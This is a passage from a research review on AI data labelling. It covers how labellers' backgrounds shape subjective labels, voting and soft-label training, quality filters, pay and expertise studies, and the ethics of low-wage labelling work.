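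Two of the four datasets record something close to the poverty that social enterprises look for. The hate-speech dataset in which age and politics jointly affected ratings includes labellers' incomes, but Maurer and colleagues found that income had no detectable effect. The international dataset records how labellers rated their own social position, which affected their ratings in combination with other characteristics, such as age among Egyptians and belief in equality among Chinese labellers. This is very weak evidence about hiring poor people, but it suggests that poor labellers in different countries may not share a point of view, and that a company could not use the fact that labellers are poor to predict how their labels would differ.

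### Why one person cannot stand for a group

A client that recruits one labeller from each group to get several points of view may get an answer that most of a group rejects. In the example where 80 per cent of a group would call a comment offensive, one in five labellers chosen this way would not. The client would need about 60 members of the group to estimate that percentage to within 10 points either way.

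People within the same group disagree a great deal in these studies. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies on questions related to gender. On a measure of agreement interpreted much like kappa, women and men each scored 0.38 within their own group, White participants 0.35, Black participants 0.44, liberals 0.39 and conservatives 0.33. These figures would be much higher if the disagreement were mainly between groups.

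Treating one member as typical of a group is a version of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring what an individual is like from the average of their group. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group membership helps to predict individuals. They trained models to predict how each of 5,002 American labellers would judge comments for toxicity, using that person's answers on other comments. One version also had a component shared by all labellers of the same sex, age band, education or sexual orientation. A control version kept this component but shuffled people among the groups at random.

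The real groups helped no more than the random ones. On a scale where 100 is perfect prediction, the models scored 67.7 for men with real groups and 67.6 with random groups. For women, the scores were 62.3 and 62.4. None of the differences was significant. The models already had about 22 answers from each person, and adding the person's age to these made no detectable difference. Group membership could still help predict the views of someone who has not yet labelled anything. Orlikowski and colleagues also expect it to help more with material that attacks the groups in question, because the comments in their data covered toxicity in general.

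Categories can also combine people with very different views. In the model of Mohammadi and colleagues, if a White European labeller has a 50 per cent chance of calling a tweet sexist, a similar Black European has a chance of about 85 per cent, and a similar Black labeller living in Africa about 24 per cent. If these estimates are right, a European company that hired in Africa to hear Black views on sexism would get nearly the opposite of what Black Europeans would tell it. The estimates come from fairly small groups, and the same doubt about language applies.

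### What a majority vote does with a mixed pool

On a subjective task, the mix of labellers can decide the final label even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 30 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B would call a comment offensive. If a fifth of the pool comes from group B, the chance that a randomly chosen labeller objects is

$$0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.80 = 0.40$$

The client draws five people at random and takes the majority answer. The comment is flagged if three, four or five of them object. Writing $p$ for the chance that any one of them does, the probability of a flag is

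$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

With $p = 0.40$, this probability is 0.32. If half the pool comes from group B, $p$ rises to 0.55 and the probability to 0.59.

| Share of pool from group B | One labeller objects | Majority of 5 flags it | Majority of 25 flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| A fifth | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Half | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| All | 0.80 | 0.94 | over 0.99 |

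Hiring more labellers from the same pool makes the result more predictable but not fairer to group B. When a fifth of the pool is from group B, a panel of 25 is less likely to flag the comment than a panel of five, because a larger sample more reliably reproduces the pool's majority view. Reserving one of the five places for group B does not help either. The panel then has a 0.30 probability of flagging the comment, slightly lower than with random selection, which sometimes puts two or three members of group B on the same panel.

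The mix of labellers matters much less on an objective task. If every labeller has an 80 per cent chance of being right, a majority of five is right 94 per cent of the time, whatever groups the five belong to. Groups may differ somewhat in accuracy, as they did on the reading task in POPQUORN. If one group were right 75 per cent of the time and the other 85 per cent, panels of five drawn from only one group would be right 90 and 97 per cent of the time. This gap is much smaller than the one between 0.16 and 0.94 on the offensive comment. The client could close it by training people or adding labellers, whereas training could not settle whether the comment is offensive.

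### Training on individual answers

Engineers can avoid the vote by training a model on the individual answers. One method is to give the model the share of labellers who objected, known as a soft label. If two people out of five call a comment offensive, majority voting tells the model that the right answer is 0, while a soft label tells it 0.4. Training then penalises the model according to

$$L = -\left[0.4 \log q + 0.6 \log(1 - q)\right]$$

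where $q$ is the probability that the model gives to "offensive". The penalty is smallest when $q$ equals 0.4, so the model learns to report that opinion is divided. A website could then decide to review any comment on which the model expects more than, say, a quarter of people to object.

A soft label still depends on who was in the pool. If group B makes up a fifth of the labellers, the model will learn about 0.40 for the comment in the example, and engineers cannot tell from that number that 80 per cent of group B objected. They need to know who gave each answer. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran proposed a model in 2022 that converts a comment into a set of numbers used for all labellers, then passes them to a separate small component for each labeller, trained only on that person's answers. The model predicts each labeller's answer, and engineers can combine the predictions in any way they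 choose. Aroyo and colleagues report that this improved results on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech. Orlikowski and colleagues built their own models on the same design and showed that it can handle thousands of labellers.

In a related 2022 system by Gordon and colleagues, the model predicts individual people's answers and the user chooses a "jury", the mix of people whose predicted answers count. Giving group B half the seats would raise the expected share of objections to the example comment from 0.40 to 0.55 without any new labels. People can then debate the mix, which recruitment would otherwise set without discussion. But predictions for group B depend on data from group B, and a pool with only three of its members would give poor ones. Gordon and colleagues found that including group information helped, though Orlikowski and colleagues point out that the comparison was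 with a model that predicted only the combined label, so the benefit may have come from modelling individuals.

All these methods require the client to keep each person's answers, and two require knowing which answers came from the same person. Jury selection also requires details such as race, politics or sexual orientation, which many labellers may not want an employer to have.

### Whether the trained models behave differently

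In 2019 two groups of researchers found that toxicity classifiers, which websites use to find abusive comments, wrongly flagged text in African American English. One possible cause is that labellers mistook features of the dialect for abuse. Sap and colleagues found partial support for this, since conservatives and people with more traditional values rated such posts as more offensive. But Black and White labellers rated them similarly, so replacing White labellers with Black ones might not remove the bias.

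Sap and colleagues ran their 571 posts through Perspective API, a widely used commercial service that scores text for toxicity, to see whose judgements its scores resembled. On anti-Black posts, the scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of labellers who scored high on racist beliefs, and 0.17 with those of labellers who scored low. The difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). On posts in African American English, the scores agreed slightly but not significantly more with White labellers than with Black ones, and clearly more with women than with men. Sap and colleagues call this a pilot study. It cannot show that the people who labelled the service's training data held racist beliefs, because a program that relies heavily on swear words would also miss politely worded racism.

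Engineers can also reduce such a bias by changing the model. Aroyo and colleagues describe work by Halevy and others, who did this by adding a component specialised in African American English to a hate-speech detector.

Ali and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on how the choice of labellers affects a model. Each of their 1,095 participants rated five chatbot replies for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Women rated the replies as more toxic than men did. Conservatives found them more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants found them more emotionally aware than White participants did. The researchers then trained separate copies of seven small and medium-sized language models on each group's ratings, using equal numbers of ratings.

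| Ratings used for training | Measure | Advantage of the first group's model |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal or conservative | Emotional awareness | 5.0 points |
| White or Black | Emotional awareness | 4.7 points |
| Women or men | Toxicity | 3.4 points |

In every comparison, the group that had judged the original replies more severely produced the better result. This makes sense, because a severe judge gives the model more examples of what to avoid. But it is odd to call this an improvement in emotional awareness when the groups disagreed about which replies were emotionally aware. The experiment shows that changing the labellers changes the model's score on a fixed measure by a few points. It does not show whether users in each group would prefer the model trained on their own group's ratings, which matters more for the case for diversity.

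Ali and colleagues also found that training on all the individual ratings cut toxicity about 53 per cent more than training on the majority answer. This effect was larger than any difference between groups, but the two training sets differed in size. There were 5,475 individual toxicity ratings and only 1,761 replies, so majority voting left at most a third as many examples for training. Separating the value of disagreement from the value of more data would require training sets of equal size. Training on five-point ratings also reduced toxicity about 22 per cent more than training on yes-or-no ratings.

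Ren and colleagues trained a model to predict average ratings of speech quality without telling it who the listeners were, then compared its predictions with men's and women's ratings separately. Its average squared error was 0.37 against men's ratings and 0.43 against women's, even though each recording in the training data had more female listeners than male. Ren and colleagues conclude that the averages reflect men's standards. An alternative explanation is that women's ratings were more spread out, which makes them harder for any model to predict.

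They then trained a second model with additional outputs for men and women. Its error fell to 0.33 against men's ratings and 0.37 against women's, and the gap narrowed. But the second model's general output, which predicts the average of all listeners, did almost as well for men and equally well for women. Knowing whether the listener was a man or a woman therefore added almost nothing when predicting ratings. The improvement must have come from the extra training signal, which random groups might also have provided. Ren and colleagues did not test this with the shuffled control that Orlikowski and colleagues used.

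Mohammadi and colleagues asked four language models from 2024 to answer as particular kinds of people, which companies might hope to do instead of recruiting labellers from varied backgrounds. The instructions gave details such as the person's sex, age, ethnicity, education and region. Accuracy on the sexism labels mostly stayed the same or fell. The better of the two OpenAI models went from 79 to 78 per cent in English and from 81 to 80 per cent in Spanish, while one of Meta's fell from 64 to 58 per cent in Spanish. Newer models may be better at imitation. The test was also poorly suited to this purpose, because the researchers combined each set of six answers by majority vote, which would tend to hide any differences between the imitated people.

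Language models already replace human labellers on some tasks, and the choice of model also affects errors. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 label the same 25,974 German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. GPT-5.2 labelled 21.8 per cent of the comments as hostile and Qwen3.5 labelled 30.6 per cent. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels had a similar balance of false alarms and misses to those trained on human labels, and scored better overall at about a tenth of the cost. Classifiers trained on Qwen3.5's labels flagged too many comments about border control and competition for jobs.

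"Too many" here means more than the majority of six German-speaking crowd workers thought right. A specialist who labelled 120 of the test comments without seeing the workers' answers agreed with the majority on 88 per cent of them, and on 96 per cent of those where the workers were unanimous. Agreement must have been much lower on the comments that divided the workers, and there six other people's labels might have given a different number of false alarms for the same classifier.

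## Studies of how hiring, pay and instructions affect label quality

Researchers have rarely examined the labels that social enterprises produce. Clients choosing a supplier therefore have little direct evidence on whether people hired through a charity or social enterprise label as well as anyone else, or whether their pay and conditions affect label quality. Researchers have more often studied factors that vary between suppliers, such as what labellers know, how they are paid and what instructions they receive.

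### People who know the subject at first hand

In *Comparing Generic and Community-Situated Crowdsourcing for Data Validation*, Rubya, Numainville and Yarosh (2020) tested three ways of finding people to check lists of Alcoholics Anonymous meetings. Local groups publish their own lists, and nobody keeps a complete one. Software can collect the web pages, but people have to catch its mistakes. Labellers decided whether a page listed meetings, checked the day, time and address of highlighted meetings, and looked for meetings that the software had missed.

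The first group were general labellers on Mechanical Turk. The second were Mechanical Turk workers who said they belonged to a 12-step programme (Alcoholics Anonymous or a similar fellowship) and answered three screening questions. Workers in both groups earned $2.50 each. The third group were unpaid volunteers who responded to an advertisement on InTheRooms, an online community for people in recovery.

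| | General labellers | Self-declared members | InTheRooms volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a page of meetings | 56.4% | 60.5% | 72.1% |
| Checking a meeting's details | 71.5% | 73.5% | 76.9% |
| Spotting a missed meeting | 79.8% | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Time to recruit | 1 week | 2 weeks | 2 months |
| Cost per person, with fees and advertising | $3.13 | $3.18 | $13.33 |

The volunteers' advantage was largest on the first task, where the general labellers did little better than random guessing between "yes" and "no", which would be right half the time. Rubya and colleagues found that some of the pages on which the groups disagreed listed events or office hours, and only people from the recovery community had recognised that these were not meetings. The three groups did not differ significantly at spotting missed meetings, which required little inside knowledge.

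The accuracy figures leave out "not sure" answers, which the volunteers gave for 9.5 per cent of pages and the general labellers for 2.1 per cent. If every "not sure" counted as a mistake, the volunteers' score would fall to about 65 per cent and the general labellers' to about 55 per cent, so skipping hard pages explains only part of the gap.

The effects of knowledge and motivation are harder to separate, because the researchers did not assign people to groups at random. The volunteers wanted to help others in recovery, while the paid labellers had a reason to hurry. General labellers spent about four minutes on the first task and volunteers almost six. Comparing the general labellers with the self-declared members should help, since both groups received the same pay, and the members scored only four points higher. But some of them may have lied about their membership, because anyone could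 look up the answer to the one screening question that tested knowledge.

Volunteers were the most expensive group, because the advertisement cost $6,000. Whether they were worth the money depends on the task. If labellers' mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three general labellers would get about 80 per cent of meeting details right for $9.38, which beats one volunteer at $13.33. On the first task, matching one volunteer would take a vote of about 21 general labellers and cost about $66, because a majority vote helps very little when each person is close to guessing.

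These results support hiring people who know the subject. Social enterprises that select workers by low income can expect a similar benefit only when those workers know something the task requires, such as a language or dialect.

### The studies behind Karya

Karya began as a research project at Microsoft, starting with language work. For *Exploring Crowdsourced Work in Low-Resource Settings*, Chopra, Medhi Thies and colleagues (2019) asked people in rural India to type out handwritten Marathi and Hindi words on cheap smartphones. The participants were fairly new to digital devices and read mainly their local languages. Over two weeks they typed 96.7 per cent of the words correctly, and the researchers judged that a platform employing such people would perform about as well as a professional transcription firm.

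Manu Chopra, the lead author, later became Karya's chief executive, so the study comes from people with a stake in the idea. A later paper he co-wrote reports that rural communities outperformed traditional firms at a similar cost. The original study's summary reports only comparable performance, which is the safer conclusion.

*Crowdsourcing Speech Data for Low-Resource Languages from Low-Income Workers* (Abraham, Goel and colleagues, 2020) compared recordings of Marathi sentences by three groups of 12 people. One group lived in Amale, a tribal village without a mobile signal, and another in a slum in Kolhapur where most families had a member affected by leprosy. Local charities helped the researchers work in both places. The third group were engineering students in Mumbai, the kind of people who usually do this work in India. Everyone used the same app and earned 3,000 rupees (about $45)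 for 3,000 sentences, a little more than the minimum wage for two weeks of full-time work.

There was no good Marathi speech recogniser to judge the recordings, so the researchers adapted one built for Hindi. The software converted each recording to text, and the recording counted as aligned if the text matched the sentence on the screen closely enough. The researchers then trained the software on some of the new recordings and tested it again on others they had kept back.

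| Group | Aligned before training | Aligned after training | Still faulty when a person listened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 67.6% | 71.2% | about 18% |
| Rural poor | 63.9% | 81.7% | about 15% |
| Urban poor | 65.1% | 76.9% | about 16% |

Alignment is a rough measure of quality because software can fail on a good recording. Abraham and colleagues listened to about 30 failed recordings from each group and found that many were fine, especially the students'. The last column subtracts these from the failures. The remaining differences of two or three points are too small to establish with samples of 30, which suggests that the three groups were about equally good.

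The training improved the software most on the rural recordings, and the researchers conclude that the original version had been trained on too little speech of that kind. That would be a benefit of recruiting in villages, but there are other possible explanations. With only 12 speakers in each group, the software may have learned individual voices if the same people also supplied the test recordings. The villagers also read more slowly, averaging 4.7 seconds per sentence compared with the students' 3.7, which may have made their speech easier to recognize.

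Many students called the work boring, but nobody in the village or the slum did. People there read the stories together and helped older relatives with the phones. These differences may matter for a long project, though the study lasted only two weeks.

Accuracy may be lower when people work through an ordinary phone call. In *ReCall* (Vashistha, Garg and Anderson, 2019), 24 low-income rural residents transcribed speech by phone with 85 per cent accuracy. They completed 29,000 small tasks and earned 20,500 rupees in total, or about 0.7 rupees a task. The 85 per cent cannot be compared directly with the 96.7 per cent for typing handwritten words, because understanding speech and reading handwriting are different skills. These studies support hiring poor people for language work, but none involved subjective judgements, so they provide little evidence of the points of view such people would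 bring to a toxicity task.

### Whether better pay buys better labels

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether higher pay makes labellers more careful. In the study, 2,784 Americans checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggested value, and decided whether the value was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions by hand so that they could control the mistakes, but told participants that AI had produced them. They told a randomly chosen half that the most accurate 10 per cent would get a bonus of £0.75 on top of their £1.95.

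The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy. But it was a weak incentive, as someone with an average chance of winning could expect to gain only

$$0.10 \times £0.75 = £0.075$$

or about 4 per cent of their basic pay. Summarising earlier experiments, Beck and colleagues report mixed results. Some found that payment by results made people try harder, others found no effect, and higher flat pay did not consistently improve labels. Rubya and colleagues reviewed an overlapping set of studies and describe a similar pattern, in which higher pay could attract more labellers without improving their work.

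These experiments tested only small changes in payment for short tasks on crowd platforms. They did not measure the effects of a living wage or a year's contract, which could affect quality in other ways, for example by keeping experienced workers in the job or sparing them a second one. The evidence that working conditions matter comes from other studies, such as the trial in West Bengal in which women who switched from working in an office to working at home became slightly less accurate.

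Beck and colleagues found that whether labellers caught a mistake depended much more on its type than on the bonus. They caught 82 per cent of mistyped numbers and about 77 per cent of values taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31 per cent of mistakes that required understanding the rules about which emissions counted, although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. A client with errors of this last kind would probably do better to spend money on training and clearer instructions than on bonuses.

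The researchers also varied how much work it took to report an error. Half of the labellers only had to mark a value as wrong, while the others also had to type the right one. Those who had to type a correction reported fewer real errors but also marked fewer correct values as wrong, so overall accuracy was similar, at 68 per cent with the extra step and 66 per cent without it. A client who mainly wants to catch errors would still do better without the extra step. Daily targets in outsourcing companies may also discourage reporting, because a labeller who stops to report a doubtful image falls behind.

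### What practice adds

Short contracts can lower label quality if labellers improve with practice but leave before the client benefits. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people in Poland look for 20 manipulation techniques, such as flattery or making a large request to get a smaller one accepted, in AI-written conversations aimed at teenagers. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the others were teenagers, parents and teachers. Each person labelled 30 conversations, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch.

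On the second attempt, labellers took an average of 5.9 minutes per conversation, down from 6.6, and were more confident. They were also more aware of the difficulty, and their ratings of the workload rose from 51 to 61 out of 100. Agreement between labellers barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale similar to kappa, and the difference could easily be chance. The experts' agreement rose from 0.383 to 0.405, while that of the others fell very slightly.

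To find out whether the later labels were more useful, Markiewicz and colleagues gave a language model 30 labelled conversations as examples and tested it on the conversations labelled in the middle of the project. With examples from the second attempt, the match between the model's answers and the labellers' rose from 0.521 to 0.536, where 1 is a perfect match. Training a smaller model on all the labels gave an even smaller gain.

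The test labels came from the same 25 people, who had attended a question-and-answer session after their first attempt. Their later labels could match the test better because they had settled into a consistent way of answering, rather than because their judgement had improved. No group repeated the 30 conversations without the practice in between, so part of the time saved may come from the labellers having seen them before.

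The study gives some support to the view, held by the managers at Sama who preferred graduates, that people with relevant education learn more from the work. But psychologists have specialist knowledge of manipulation that a degree in another subject would not provide. Four weeks is also too short to show what a labeller gains in a year, the period that matters when choosing between a short contract and a long one.

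### Categories that labellers cannot change

Even a varied and experienced workforce can only choose from the answers a client offers. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* is based on several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two impact-sourcing companies. The one in Buenos Aires employed about 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid them the legal minimum salary. The one in Sofia used about 60 freelancers, nearly all refugees and migrants from the Middle East. Both workforces might be expected to bring unusual points of view to the data.

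One client of the Sofia company ordered labels for photographs of people, for a facial recognition system in mobile phones. Labellers had to draw a box round each face and record the person's sex, age group and ethnicity. The client's list of ethnicities was "Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino, Afroamerican". It had no separate category for people from the Middle East, so most of the labellers could not have used it to describe themselves precisely.

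Nobody on the team objected, and the project manager called the task easy. When the researchers asked what happened if someone was unsure, the founder said they consulted the client and "usually obey everything that they say". An intern assessing the company's social impact thought clients preferred suppliers who asked few questions. She also said it was hard to explain the subtleties of race and gender to people with a different first language. The labellers may have had doubts they did not mention, since several spoke limited English and the interviews took place at work.

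The companies also worked to make labellers' answers consistent. On a project about damaged cars, the founder in Sofia called "alignment meetings" whenever labellers drew or graded the damage differently. This is sensible for the outline of a scratch, because an insurer needs consistent answers. Using the same procedure for the faces would remove disagreements that might have shown that the categories did not fit.

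The researchers saw an exception in Buenos Aires, where a potential client had asked several companies to count vehicles at a petrol station and left each of them to invent the categories. The team started with five and added more as they met pick-ups and semi-trucks, but they found the freedom uncomfortable. A quality analyst said that "we try to guess what the client would value the most". This suggests that removing the instructions is not enough to bring out labellers' own views if the client still decides who gets the next order. It does not show that labellers have no such views, because the team was competing for a contract, which would make anyone cautious.

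### Filters that mistake disagreement for carelessness

After collecting labels, many clients remove people who seem to have answered carelessly. Some filters use evidence other than the labels, such as impossibly fast work. Others use only the labels, scoring each person by how well their answers match everyone else's and removing those with the lowest scores.

Suppose a pool of labellers judges 100 comments, and the majority finds 20 of them offensive. One labeller clicks "harmless" every time without reading. Another reads carefully, flags the same 20, and also flags 25 that the majority missed. The first matches the majority on 80 comments and the second on 75, so a filter based on raw agreement would remove the careful labeller before the careless one.

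Better filters allow for this. MACE, a widely used one, treats every answer as either the truth or spam. If $t$ is the true label, the probability that a labeller gives the answer $a$ is

$$P(a \mid t) = \theta \, [a = t] + (1 - \theta)\, \zeta_a$$

Here $\theta$ is the labeller's competence, the probability that they give the true answer instead of spamming, and $\zeta_a$ is how often they pick $a$ when they spam. The bracket equals 1 if the answer is true and 0 if not. The program estimates the true labels and everyone's competence together. If it treats the majority's answers as true, the best-fitting competence is 0 for the person who always clicks "harmless" and 0.69 for the careful one.

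| Labeller | Matches the majority | Kappa with the majority | MACE competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always clicks "harmless" | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Flags the same 20 comments and 25 more | 75% | 0.47 | 0.69 |

MACE and kappa both rank the two people correctly. But the careful labeller's MACE score is still 0.31 below the maximum of 1, because MACE treats every answer that differs from the truth as spam. A client who discards a fixed share of the pool may remove people who sincerely disagree once the obvious spammers are gone.

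Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how often this happens. They needed data that still included the spammers, and only two of the 22 datasets they considered were suitable. One was the chatbot safety ratings from Aroyo and colleagues, including the answers of the 19 people Aroyo's team had removed as spammers. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk labellers about their work, 40 of them spammers. The researchers ranked the labellers with MACE, average kappa and a third method, CrowdTruth, and removed more and more people from the bottom of each ranking.

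The filters worked best when they removed very few people. On the safety ratings, MACE and kappa were most accurate at telling spammers from genuine labellers when they removed 2 to 4 per cent of the pool. On the survey, no method did better than removing nobody. Removing more than about 5 per cent moved the average answers further from those of the genuine labellers. CrowdTruth reduced the variety of answers most. Spammers made up 15 and 19 per cent of the two pools, so a client who tried to remove them all with these filters would also remove many genuine labellers.

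The filters failed partly because their designers generally expected spammers to answer at random. Fleisig and colleagues found that most real spammers' answers varied about as much as anyone else's, and the few who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with other people more often than a genuine labeller with unusual opinions does.

The problem is greatest on subjective tasks. It also affects research on labellers' backgrounds, because Pei and Jurgens used MACE to exclude people from POPQUORN. If the filter removed some sincere dissenters, the differences between groups in that dataset may be smaller than in the original pool. Two datasets are few, but both are consistent with this mechanism. A client who wants to keep minority opinions can rely more on evidence such as working speed, and remove people for their answers only in extreme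 cases.

### Labels that a computer suggests first

Software that draws the first box or suggests the first label saves time but gives everyone the same starting point. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) had 18 university volunteers label events in surveillance-style videos as normal or abnormal. Each volunteer labelled five videos from scratch and five in which a model had already marked the events and suggested labels.

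With suggestions, the average time per video fell by 23 per cent, from 190 to 146 seconds. Agreement between labellers rose from 0.62 to 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the change was in when labellers marked events as starting and ending. The spread in end times fell by about two-fifths, while the variety in the kinds of event named hardly changed. The variety in choices between normal and abnormal fell by about 6 per cent.

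The volunteers relabelled half of the suggested events and left only 24 per cent unchanged. This is fairly reassuring, since agreeing on the second at which a fight starts is usually an improvement. But Gutiérrez and colleagues point out that people can edit a suggestion and still be influenced by it, and that a pilot with 18 volunteers is too small to detect whether minority interpretations disappeared. The volunteers also had no daily target, so they may have edited more than labellers at an outsourcing company would.

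The emissions experiment gives more reason to worry, because 69 per cent of labellers accepted a suggested value that broke one of the rules. If five people judged such a value independently and the client took the majority answer, adding labellers would make the result worse. The panel would reject the value only about 18 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for a single labeller. The labels would agree well, so a client who judged quality by agreement would think they were good. However, everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes people would have made unaided.

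Accuracy also varied with who checked the suggestions. Beck and colleagues surveyed some of the labellers about AI a week before the task. The more sceptical ones caught more mistakes and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct values. The study did not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. Social enterprises' impact figures do not include this kind of diversity, though it was linked to accuracy on a task with right answers.

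### The missing comparison between suppliers

There appears to be no published study comparing labels from a working social enterprise and an ordinary commercial supplier given the same order. The closest study, by Chopra and colleagues, compared a transcription firm with people using an experimental app.

Suppliers' own quality figures cannot fill the gap. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* reports that managers at several impact-sourcing companies defined quality as doing what the client expects. A claim of 98 per cent accuracy therefore usually describes how well the work matched one client's specification after several rounds of correction, and another supplier's 98 per cent may refer to easier work. Suppliers also use quality figures as a sales tool. The analyst in Buenos Aires expected that clients who received useful quality data would "probably buy more hours".

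A fair comparison would send identical items, instructions and software to several suppliers of each kind, without telling them it was a test. Some items would have known answers, so that independent checkers who did not know which supplier had labelled them could count mistakes. Other items would be subjective, and for these the suppliers would return every labeller's answer instead of one agreed label. The researchers would record the price, the hours, the rounds of correction and what the labellers earned, because a supplier might achieve the same accuracy through better training or unpaid overtime.

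In a study comparing the accuracy of social enterprises and commercial firms, the number of companies would matter more than the number of items. If the study included only one of each, a good manager or a bad week could explain any difference, and labelling more images would not rule that out. To detect a difference between 95 and 97 per cent accuracy, each kind of supplier would need to label about 1,500 items, or somewhat more because one person's mistakes tend to be alike.

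Even then, the result would combine the effects of whom a company hires and how it treats them. A social enterprise could separate the two by randomly giving some new recruits a year's contract and others its usual short one, then comparing their labels on the same items. The experiment would need only one willing company, and it would also show whether secure work improves labels enough to cover its cost.

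## Ethical arguments and the rules that have followed

A client might owe labellers secure contracts even if the contracts turned out not to improve labels and the client had no commercial reason to pay for them. Philosophers have argued for decades, mostly about clothing factories, over whether an employer can wrong people by giving them a job that leaves them better off.

### Whether a job that helps someone can still wrong her

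Alan Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (1996) supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate. Wertheimer argues that exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them, and that this can happen even in a deal that benefits both sides. Suppose an Egyptian labeller could earn $1.01 an hour elsewhere, the average in Egypt, and an hour of labelling is worth $6 to the client. Any wage between the two leaves both sides better off than no deal. At $1.22 an hour, the average DiPLab found, the labeller gains 21 cents and the client gains $4.78, or 96 per cent of the joint gain, ignoring the platform's fee.

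Wertheimer judged whether a deal was fair by comparing its price with the one that informed people would reach in a competitive market, where neither side had a special hold over the other. He did not think a lopsided split was enough to make a deal unfair, and by his standard some low pay is fair. Sama had far more applicants than jobs, which would hold wages down however many companies were hiring. But clients on crowd platforms seem to have considerable power over pay. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2020), estimated that a client on Mechanical Turk who cut pay by 10 per cent would lose only about 1 per cent of its labellers. In a competitive market, most labellers would leave for a client who paid more.

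Matt Zwolinski is more sceptical that low pay can be wrong. In *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007), he argues that a worker's decision to take a factory job deserves respect, because it is her own and because it shows what she prefers among her options. He also finds it odd to blame a company that hires poor people on bad terms more than one that does nothing for them. Philosophers call the underlying idea the nonworseness claim. For a client ordering labels from Nairobi, it runs as follows:

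1. The client would do nothing wrong by hiring nobody in Nairobi.
2. Compared with that, a low-paid job is better for the labeller, who agrees to it, and worse for nobody.
3. A choice that is better for someone and worse for nobody cannot be morally worse than a permissible one.

So the client does nothing wrong by offering the job, however little it pays.

Premise 2 is often true, as the gains in the Nairobi trial suggest, but it fails for some labellers. Someone who spends an hour on a task and isn't paid because the client rejects the work is worse off than if she had never started. A labeller who develops post-traumatic stress from material that nobody warned him about may also be worse off, even on a good wage. These are ordinary harms, and objecting to them doesn't require a theory of mutually beneficial exploitation.

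Premise 3 is open to a more philosophical reply. In *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017), Joe Horton imagines two children inside a collapsing building. A passer-by may stay outside, because going in to help would crush his arms. But if he goes in and can save both children with no further harm to himself, it would be wrong to save only one. So an act can be wrong even if it does more good than a permissible alternative. The same reasoning counts against a client who could easily treat labellers better and does not. Warning people which tasks contain pornography, or explaining why it rejected their work, costs a client almost nothing. Higher wages cost much more, so the comparison gives much weaker support for a living wage.

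In *Needs Exploitation* (2008), Jeremy Snyder argues that everyone has a general duty to help people in need but is fairly free to choose whom to help. An employer loses much of that freedom when its staff depend on the job for necessities, and it owes them a wage that covers their basic needs. This duty is weaker when workers depend less on the employer, and it doesn't require the employer to reduce itself to hardship. On this view, Sama owed more to a labeller who spent 45 hours a week in its office than a client on Microworkers owes to an Egyptian with a full-time job who labels for a few hours in the evening.

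One reply is that Snyder's duty makes it safer to hire nobody, because a client takes on a duty to every poor person it hires but can avoid this by replacing its labellers with software. It is also unclear who counts as the employer when a client, a platform and two subcontractors share the gains. Snyder's limit on sacrifice suggests that the duty should fall most heavily on whoever can pay without hardship. In labelling, that is more often a client such as Meta than an outsourcing company that depends on the client's orders.

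Wertheimer also separated whether a deal is exploitative from whether anyone should stop it. A boycott of Nairobi's labelling offices would take away the option that labellers had chosen, as Meta's departure did in 2026. Zwolinski's argument is a strong objection to such remedies, but a weak one to clients paying more or labellers bargaining for a larger share of the gain.

### When hiring the poor justifies lower pay

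Leila Janah defended Sama's pay by arguing that paying much more would distort the local labour market. Other social enterprises could argue more simply that far more people need jobs than they can hire, and that because clients buy on price, paying less lets them win more orders and hire more people. If so, a labeller who accepts slightly lower pay helps someone poorer get a job.

Raising wages can leave labellers worse off, but that depends on how clients react to prices. Suppose a company pays 400 labellers $200 a month, $80,000 in all, and raises the wage to $250. If it then had work for only 320 people, it would still pay out $80,000, so the raise costs labellers as a group money only if orders fall by more than a fifth. If wages are half of what the company charges, its prices rise by 12.5 per cent, and clients would have to be quite sensitive to price to cut their orders that much.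 The total isn't all that matters, since the 80 people who lost their jobs might be poorer than the 320 who got a raise. But a company that uses this argument should be able to show lost bids or cancelled orders, and none of the published accounts of Sama includes any.

The argument fails if the client's order has a fixed size. Labelling 100,000 street scenes takes the same number of hours whatever the labellers earn, so lower pay only increases somebody's profit, unless the client would otherwise take the order elsewhere.

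Training is a better reason for lower pay. A school leaver who needs three months to reach the client's standard costs more to train than a graduate who needs two weeks, and a company might never hire her at the full rate. Lower pay is defensible while she really is learning, if the period has an end date and she knows about it beforehand. A company that prefers graduates, as Sama's managers in Gulu did, can't justify lower pay this way because it has avoided the extra training cost.

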